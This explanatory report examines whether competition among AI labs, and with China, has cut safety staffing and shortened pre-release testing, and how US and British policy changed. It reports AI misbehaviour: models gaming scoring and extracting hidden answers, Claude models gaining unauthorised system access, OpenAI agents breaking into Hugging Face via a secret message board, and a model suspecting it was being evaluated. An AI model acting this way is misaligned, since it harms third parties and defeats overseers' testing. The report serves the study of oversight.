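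Counts can also be too high. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 25 people at one research centre, but an employee of the centre guessed in a reader comment that perhaps a quarter of them worked on advanced AI.

Even an exact count of safety staff would be too broad to show whether laboratories neglect testing, because it would include people who do other safety work. Three of the eight teams and projects that OpenAI listed have names that suggest testing new models: preparedness, dangerous-capability evaluations and alignment evaluations. If 200 people were spread evenly over all eight, 75 would work in those three, but the real number could be much higher or lower.

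Counting information security staff as safety staff can also mislead. Rivalry with China gives a laboratory a strong reason to protect its models from theft, so a race could lead it to hire more security staff without doing more safety testing. The combined count would then make the race look good for safety.

### The fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made the only well-known promise to reserve a share of a laboratory's resources for safety. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date. Taken literally, the pledge did not cover computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the promised amount would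 be only 2 percent of it.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That same month, *Fortune* cited people familiar with the team who said that it never received the share of computing power it was promised and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. More than a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

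What happened to the Superalignment team is good evidence that safety work competes with other work for scarce resources, the third of the five steps from rivalry to missed flaws. It does little to show that China was the reason, because Leike blamed the priority given to products and resigned eight months before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of how the company allocates computing power, the kind of information that OpenAI's critics would have liked to have in 2024. It also introduced measures of how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the numbers. The evaluators will have to decide how to classify work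 that improves both safety and the product, such as training that makes Claude more honest.

Money is even harder to trace. In its survey answers, OpenAI mentions a $25 billion commitment by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, including at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. But that money covers health research as well as "AI resilience", and some of it pays for testing and research outside the company, so it is a poor measure of what OpenAI spends on testing its own models.

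Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what more safety staff would cost. EconoTimes puts its personnel expenses at $3.152 billion and its revenue at $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. Divided among 5,300 employees, the expenses come to about $1.2 million per person per year, though the true average was probably higher because the company had fewer employees then. Even so, 100 more employees at that rate would cost well under 1 percent of revenue. If Anthropic has too few safety staff, wages are unlikely to be the reason. A more plausible reason is that few people can do the work, and they could also be making its models more capable.

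### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026 several people who worked on safety or policy left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, described some of them as researchers whose job was to build guardrails for the most powerful models. The newsletter Memorandum listed the departures. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned with a public warning about global risks. Zoe Hitzig left OpenAI and criticised its advertising plans. OpenAI dismissed a vice president of product policy after disagreements over an "adult mode", and reportedly disbanded its Mission Alignment team.

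These cases show that safety and policy staff were in conflict with their employers, but advertising and adult content are commercial matters that would have come up even without a Chinese competitor. The end of Mission Alignment may not have reduced the number of people working on safety, because a company that disbands a team may keep its members in other jobs.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in the first of seven posts, which drew 169 million views according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence that improves itself. Coxon built models, so his departure did not reduce the number of people testing them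 for safety. His account is useful evidence because he had worked inside both companies, on the side that a race would be expected to favour.

Anthropic's leaders mostly agreed with Coxon. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, paddo reports, but he still intended Anthropic to keep developing AI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, went further, saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. People who resign are often unhappy for several reasons and may exaggerate. Hubinger's answer is more damaging than Coxon's criticism because he had kept his job and had every incentive to defend the company.

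By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too. According to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, published by Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's job gave him a better view of testing than Coxon had, since safety reports describe a company's tests and their results. But his complaint about culture does not establish whether testers had too little time or too few colleagues, or whether managers ignored their results.

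### More than 100 engineers change jobs

The best counter-evidence came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced steps to make Anthropic's work safer, including a delay in training its next model. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that it was now moving more than 100 others. Most came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, which train and run Anthropic's models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that this second group included several senior leaders.

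The second move involves only about 2 percent of Anthropic's workforce, but it is large relative to the safety team. Olson counted about 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined in March. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, adding 100 people would expand the team by more than half. The real increase may be smaller, because Anthropic has probably hired more safety staff since then and some of the newcomers will work on information security, which Olson may not have counted. The newcomers will also need time to learn the work.

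Anthropic gave up some capability research to move these engineers, who had been building models. Hiring 100 extra testers would not have required that. The decision is evidence against a simple version of the worry, in which no laboratory can shift resources to safety while rivals press ahead. Amodei was still thinking about the foreign rival, and wrote in the same essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

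Anthropic's reasons are less clear. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the changes, but in July the company had reported that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to alignment problems, including the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Outside pressure had also grown. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, days after a coalition declared that it was not a safe laboratory.

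Amodei thinks rivals can raise one another's standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits who chose it for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This competition for staff, which the models of Armstrong and Gan leave out, would matter in an industry where good researchers are scarce. But the evidence for its effect is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and Amodei concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

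### What a small team means for each release

A laboratory with 60 people testing models would have 15 person-years of work for each model if it released four major models a year, but only 7.5 if it released eight with the same staff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. A minor update needs fewer new tests than a new generation, so the burden is somewhat smaller than the number of releases implies.

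It may be better to judge the size of a safety team against the speed of progress. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If each step forward takes the same effort to check, a testing team would have had to double within the year to keep up. A team that grew by half would have had a quarter less staff time for each step. Shorter testing windows make the problem worse, because work that two people could do in four weeks may need four people if it has to be done in two weeks.

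Small teams also depend heavily on individuals. At a company with two or three safety staff, as xAI reportedly had, a single resignation removes at least a third of them. The loss can be serious in a larger group too, since much of a tester's skill lies in knowing how to draw out a model's abilities, which people don't always write down. When Sharma left, Anthropic lost the head of a research area. A company can hire a replacement, but a launch due the following month may go ahead before that person has learned the job.

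### How much of the work AI can do

All these sums assume that people do the testing. By late 2026 AI did a growing part of it.

In one case, automation replaced human testers almost directly. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways past its safeguards, and in February 2026 it set a goal of matching hundreds of participants with an internal method. It built an automated system and compared its results with those of bounties run from April to September on its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as met on 6 October, almost three months early. The task suits automation because a program can try thousands of attacks and easily check which ones get through.

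In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If these results hold for frontier models, a safety team could do far more than its headcount suggests.

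As its title indicates, the paper covers only failures that somebody had already characterised and found a way to measure, so the agents could try a method, look at the score and try again. Testers of a new frontier model have to look for flaws that nobody has described, and decide which of many possible investigations is worth their time.

AI models have been much weaker at judgments of that sort. In *TASTE*, also from August, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Even a model that guessed would score 60 percent or more about once in 30 attempts. Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored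 close to chance and the third scored below it.

Automation speeds up model development as well as safety work. METR's researchers believed that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. If agents double the output of both safety staff and model builders, the safety team is no closer to catching up. It may fall further behind, because people have to check the safety agents' conclusions, and an agent with the same flaw as the model it is testing may fail to report that flaw.

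As agents take over more of the work, the number of safety staff will also become a worse guide to how much testing a company can do. Agents run on the same processors that train and serve models, so a team of 50 with plenty of computing power might test more thoroughly than a team of 200 that struggles to get enough, as Leike's team did.

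## Has testing before release become shorter, and is rivalry the reason?

Even a large safety team with plenty of computing power needs time to test a model before its release. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, some testers of a newer model, o3, had only days, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

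### From six months to a few days

The newspaper's sources were eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They complained that tests had become less thorough as well as shorter. OpenAI had also committed to a demanding misuse test, in which specialists further train a copy of the model on specially prepared data to see how much it could help someone build, for example, a biological weapon. The Decoder writes that the company had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models.

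Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates how much testing has shortened. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 in total, while the "days" are the time some individual testers had with o3. Others had longer. According to OpenAI's system card (the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release) for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, METR's work lasted 15 days. That was not a sudden drop for METR, which had about ten days with o1, an earlier OpenAI model, in 2024. Those ten days were too short to determine which of the model's failures came from faults in the test set-up.

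In fifteen days, METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at one programming task, for example by overwriting the timer meant to measure its program's speed. But METR used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps, and expected that more effort would have drawn out higher scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR described the evaluation as done "in a relatively short time".

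METR also tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training finishes. A former OpenAI employee told the *Financial Times* that this was bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Early access gives testers more time, so testing checkpoints is sensible if someone then repeats the most important tests on the released version.

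Similar complaints came from across the industry in July 2026. Some testers told Axios that they had days with a new model where they used to have weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Many also had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and they reached its usage cap too quickly to finish large evaluations before the launch.

There is no public record of when each tester gets access to each model, so the evidence for shorter testing periods consists mostly of anonymous complaints and a few dates that companies chose to publish. Testers nearly always want more time. Still, the complaints of 2025 and 2026 are specific and consistent, and OpenAI responded to the first set by defending its shorter testing as efficient.

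Some outsiders had longer and deeper access than anyone had in 2023. METR's *Updates*, a list of its work, records that a staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the autumn, two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR also studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data.

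| When | Tester and subject | Length of access |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | All testing of GPT-4 | Six months (The Decoder) |
| April 2025 | METR, on o3 and o4-mini | 15 days (OpenAI) |
| April 2025 | Some staff and outside testers, on o3 | Days (The Decoder) |
| July 2026 | Some outside testers, on new models | Days instead of weeks (Axios) |
| Early 2026 | One METR employee, on Anthropic's monitoring | Three weeks (METR) |
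| August to October 2026 | METR, on Anthropic's internal data | About 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani) |

No launch depended on the longer periods in the last two rows, so they were not testing windows. METR learned a good deal from them about how a company handles its models in general, but a new model can have flaws that its predecessors lacked.

### More launches and faster progress

Six months of testing suited a company that launched a major model every year or two. A laboratory that launched one every two months and still tested each for six would have three models in testing at any moment. OpenAI has released models at close to that pace. After GPT-5 in August 2025, it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and GPT-5.6 the following summer, and by August 2026 it was publishing a further safety report on updated versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic's four releases between September and November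 were even closer together.

Outside evaluators have not kept up with every launch, and METR has partly stopped trying to. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists nine reports on models in 2025, six of them produced with the developer's cooperation, and only two in 2026. METR has moved much of its effort to companies' internal systems and risk reports, having argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. Lack of money does not explain the drop, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

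Models also improve more between launches than they used to. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate rests partly on benchmarks, on which the company made as much progress in one year as it had in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025. Chan and Huamani report that the speed-up may be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, and that METR's staff disagreed about some of the analysis.

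If the estimate is right, a model held back for a month of testing now falls twice as far behind the best model the company could have built by then, and perhaps twice as far behind a competitor that did not wait. Faster progress therefore makes caution a greater disadvantage, even if companies are no keener to win than before.

A common defence of short testing periods is that many new models are only slightly better than their predecessors, as was the case with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person 2 hours 17 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this "time horizon" was 2 hours 42 minutes, an increase of 18 percent. METR called the new model a "low-risk incremental improvement" for the two dangers it was studying: AI that automates AI research, and AI that copies itself and evades shutdown. A short test is reasonable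 for a model like that if testers examined its predecessor thoroughly.

METR could reach its conclusion quickly partly because it relied on assurances from OpenAI that it did not verify, such as that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. If a developer tests each model only for how it differs from the previous one, small changes can add up to a model very different from the last one anyone examined in depth. Seven months later, on a newer version of its task set, METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, roughly four times as long as the earlier model's.

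### What testers lose in a short window

The most serious flaws may show up rarely, so testers have to run the model many times to catch them. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks on average, the chance of missing it in n tasks is 0.999ⁿ. A tester whose connection allows only 1,000 runs before the launch has a 37 percent chance of missing the flaw, compared with 5 percent for 3,000 runs. A shared, capped connection can therefore limit testing as much as a shorter testing period does, and the two together limit it further.

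The calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere, which is increasingly doubtful. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. This does not necessarily mean that the model was sure it was being tested or behaved differently as a result. In the worst case, however, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so only 4 percent of runs reveal anything, and 3,000 runs are as informative as 120 would otherwise be. The chance of missing the flaw then rises from 5 percent to 89 percent, and the tester would need 75,000 runs to bring it back to 5 percent.

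Testers have better options than simply repeating tests. They can build more realistic scenarios, check the model's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test, or compare its behaviour when its output does and does not mention being tested. All of these take skilled people more time than running a ready-made test. Quick evaluations are less reliable when a model can detect them, so evaluators need longer to get a reliable result. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators now have to work out how a model that can tell it is being watched would act when it isn't.

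Cheating causes a related problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400) if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. A few more weeks would have helped only if METR had used them to build tasks that the model could not cheat on.

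Good new tasks are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test based on serious, unpublished flaws in real software. To write the test responsibly, his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where Russia and North Korea also bid. Bigger tests also use more computing power.

Testers rely on weaker evidence when models reach the top of a test's scale and no harder test is available. By February 2026 Anthropic's models had done so on most of its tests of how well AI can work without human help. The company therefore based its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out. When METR (2026) first reviewed the argument, it concluded that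 the evidence did not adequately support it. A company can quickly run tests that its models already max out and truthfully report that it completed them all, so the length of the testing period alone is a poor measure of how much anyone learned.

### Evaluators who depend on goodwill

Third-party evaluators mostly get access because a company chooses to grant it. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, who attributes short windows, limited connections and expensive tests to this dependence. An evaluator that insists on another month can lose access to the next model. The company loses little by refusing, because it can launch anyway.

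METR takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts access and free use of their models. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR understood that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

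Outside evaluators work under different terms on different projects. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint report on the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside a company. METR said the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report but had no editorial control. In November, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates of how fast the company was accelerating.

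METR has still criticised companies that it depends on for access. Besides faulting Anthropic's February argument, it said in November that the company's public risk report from August understated how much development was speeding up. It could say so only because Anthropic had shown it private data. But METR is one of the best-known evaluators and is now well funded. A smaller organisation that needs the next invitation to survive has more reason to be tactful, and outsiders will not notice the criticism it leaves out.

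In September OpenAI said that it would let outside groups assess models during training as well as just before launch. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no access terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI wants assessors to follow, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay, but it gives the company some say over when the public hears of a flaw, which may be after launch. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found that both OpenAI and Anthropic were working more with outside evaluators, amid questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

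### A break-in during a test

In July 2026 OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that thousands of agents had coordinated by exchanging more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. That same month, Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by Claude models.

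A testing window protects the public by keeping a model inside the company until someone has checked it. In the Hugging Face incident, the harm reached another company before the check was over. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," wrote Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research. A longer window would not have prevented such an incident. It could make one more likely if testers spend the extra weeks giving a capable model difficult tasks in an environment it can escape, so the environment has to be secured first.

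Employees also use new models before the public does, often for AI research. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used METR's data to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with the company's public ones. Between late February and late September 2026, the internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on a capability index. Researchers interviewed in Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026) said that companies had often failed to put safeguards on this internal use. If so, a developer could allow plenty of time for testing before every launch while its staff gave a less tested model access to the company's own code.

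Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what went wrong at Hugging Face, and both organisations published their own analyses when OpenAI released its technical report in August. Six days is a short time for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, METR says such an investigation should allow investigators to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

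### Promises that depend on a rival's behaviour

Developers' safety frameworks offer the plainest written evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because some of them provide for it explicitly.

OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if another frontier developer, whether American or Chinese, releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The clause covers safeguards, so it does not permit OpenAI to skip the tests that establish how dangerous a model is.

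Anthropic went further in February 2026. Since 2023, it had promised not to train models beyond certain levels of danger unless it had adequate safeguards ready. Its revised policy separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If a rival were ahead, it could therefore continue without the protections it would like everyone to have. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The delay it announced in November doesn't show how it would act if it were behind, because its models were then at or near the front of the field.

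In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that watch each other, each firm shows restraint only while it expects the other to do the same. Clauses like these put that condition in writing. They are more honest than a promise that nobody would keep under pressure, and OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would let rivals and regulators learn of it quickly. But they also let the least careful developer weaken everyone else's commitments, and each company judges for itself whether a rival has been careless enough to justify an adjustment.

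A developer can also lighten its testing by narrowing what its framework covers. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the same revision stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That left three categories in which OpenAI measured o3 against a danger threshold: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI may have had good reasons to narrow the list, but the change removed a test that could have delayed a launch.

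### Do the people involved blame China?

Those who name a competitor mostly name other American companies. According to The Decoder, the sources in the *Financial Times* report said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Only TechBriefly adds competition from Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, and it is unclear whether that came from the eight testers or from the writer. In 2026 an Axios reporter described a race among American companies to release new models when reporting testers' complaints, but the testers quoted complained of costs and of their dependence on developers, and named no rival.

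The best evidence that Chinese competition has affected release dates comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he publicly praised the model and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". But he welcomed DeepSeek as a new competitor and did not mention national security, so he might have responded in much the same way to a rival from another country. An earlier launch also does not necessarily mean less testing, because a company can save time on marketing or on polishing the product.

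The timing suggests that Chinese competition was not the original cause of short testing periods. METR had only about ten days to test o1 in 2024, months before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Competition from China may have shortened testing further since then, but too few dates have been published to tell.

OpenAI's preferred explanation is automation. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said in 2025 that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, helped by automated tests. Anthropic's later success in automating its bug bounties suggests that this is probably part of the reason. But automation explains less well why testers complained of a lack of time and resources. If it had made the extra months unnecessary, they should have reported finishing early. Automated tests also help least with the investigations needed when models can tell they are being tested.

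OpenAI can also point to how much it publishes. Its August report on the GPT-5.6 updates is more than 26 pages long, though it only covers a revision of existing models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) treats all three models as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, and describes the safeguards as the company's "most robust yet". This is evidence against wholesale neglect, because a company that no longer cared about safety would be unlikely to document so many risks. But a long report may record many quick tests, and length doesn't guarantee candour, as METR's verdict on Anthropic's August report shows.

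Commercial rivalry therefore explains the shorter testing periods better than rivalry with China does. Faster development and cheaper tests would have shortened them somewhat even without either rivalry. Concern about national security has also slowed a launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer.

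## What have the US and British governments done to safety testing in the name of security?

The Trump administration had already abolished the main federal duty to report safety tests when it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. In under eighteen months, it went from asking developers for almost nothing to forcing a model off the market, citing national security both times.

### The reporting duty that Trump revoked

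President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the model and report its results in red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Until official guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether the model could help people make biological weapons, exploit software flaws or manipulate events, and whether it could copy itself.

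The US government's first requirement that AI developers share their test results with it was itself a national-security measure. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Competition with China only partly explains the decision. The 2024 Republican platform had already promised repeal, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation and American shares fell a week later, so neither event can have prompted it. But Trump's replacement order, signed on 23 January, made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy.

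The revocation reduced reporting more than testing. Developers kept testing under their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had separate agreements to give the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not cover every frontier laboratory or make any results public. The government lost its power to demand results from companies that had not signed an agreement.

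### Race language in the Action Plan and the order on state laws

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 put the rivalry at the centre of policy. The plan states that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence," a passage quoted in the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Yet some of its 103 recommendations would increase testing. Officials were to evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological and other weapons risks, and to support research on interpretability and control. According to the Wilson Center, agencies responded with model evaluations and new standards, among other measures. The recommendations came with no money or deadlines of their own, so the plan increased testing only where agencies acted on them.

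By December 2025, states had begun to pass the sort of AI rules that the federal government had dropped. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. That month Trump issued an order against state AI laws. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by claiming that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance". It told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and agencies to withhold some funding from states that kept them. It exempted laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchases of AI, but not laws on catastrophic risk.

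A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order threatened duties under state law but did not remove them. The Californian act was still in use the following autumn, when lawyers suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in cited it to argue that the company could not excuse itself by saying its models had acted autonomously (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

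### Two institutes change their names

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States set up an institute of the same name soon afterwards. Both replaced the word "safety" in their names within five months of Trump's return to office.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not cover bias or freedom of speech.

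The institute kept working on alignment, which was not on the list of things to drop. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with foreign and corporate partners. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 often considers whether it is in an alignment evaluation, and a body concerned only with crime or terrorism would have no reason to do that kind of work. When Britain renamed the institute, then, it cut social harms from the remit but kept research into loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

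The American change went further. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed his department's institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for national security risks, above all in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Lutnick also wanted it to assess foreign AI systems and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Loss of control was not listed as a separate task. The Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift" in overall federal policy from AI safety (such as alignment) to AI security (such as protection from cyberattacks).

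Rivalry led to some new testing, as CAISI began to examine Chinese models. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models. This work takes up testers' time but reveals nothing about the next American model.

The British institute has always been larger than the American one. Britain gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023, while Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024. Funding cuts would be better evidence of neglect than a change of name, but total funding would still not show how much went to alignment and how much to cyber and biological risks. The Congressional Research Service found that federal funding for the testing ordered in 2026 was also unclear, because Trump's order relies on existing appropriations.

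CAISI gained access to more companies' models even as its remit narrowed. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it review models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). That brought the total to five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, up from two under CAISI's old name.

### Trump cancels a signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The newsletter article *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) traces Trump's June executive order back to that announcement. The administration had spent a year removing burdens from developers, but now it wanted to see their models early.

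There was disagreement over how long before release companies could volunteer their models. Trump had been due to sign an order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS quotes him telling reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and adding that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". According to techyes, the cancelled version let companies volunteer their models between 14 and 90 days before release. The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also contrasts the month in the final text with the 90 days in an earlier draft.

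This is the most direct evidence so far that rivalry with China reduced the time for testing. Trump himself cited the rivalry, and the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30 within a fortnight. But he did not mention the review period in those remarks, and executives would have had commercial reasons to want it shorter anyway. PBS suggests that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for a competitive industry. The scheme is also voluntary, so a developer could have ignored a 90-day limit as easily as a 30-day one.

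Security concerns also had opposing effects. Fear of what a model like Mythos could do to American computer systems led to the order, and fear of losing ground to China helped to shorten it. People who ask whether national-security framing is good or bad for testing tend not to distinguish between these two fears.

### How the federal review works

The full text of the order is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register. Agencies had 60 days to set up the following process:

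1. They build a classified set of tests that measure how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and defends government networks, decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that definition.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
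5. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who use the model to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before the public gets it.

The 30 days end when the partners get access, so the public may wait longer. That is more time than METR had with o3, but officials may not spend it on safety testing in the usual sense. binarybreakaway describes the access as a chance to scan federal systems and critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities. Giving defenders a head start is a sensible response to a model that can hack, but it would not test what else the model might do.

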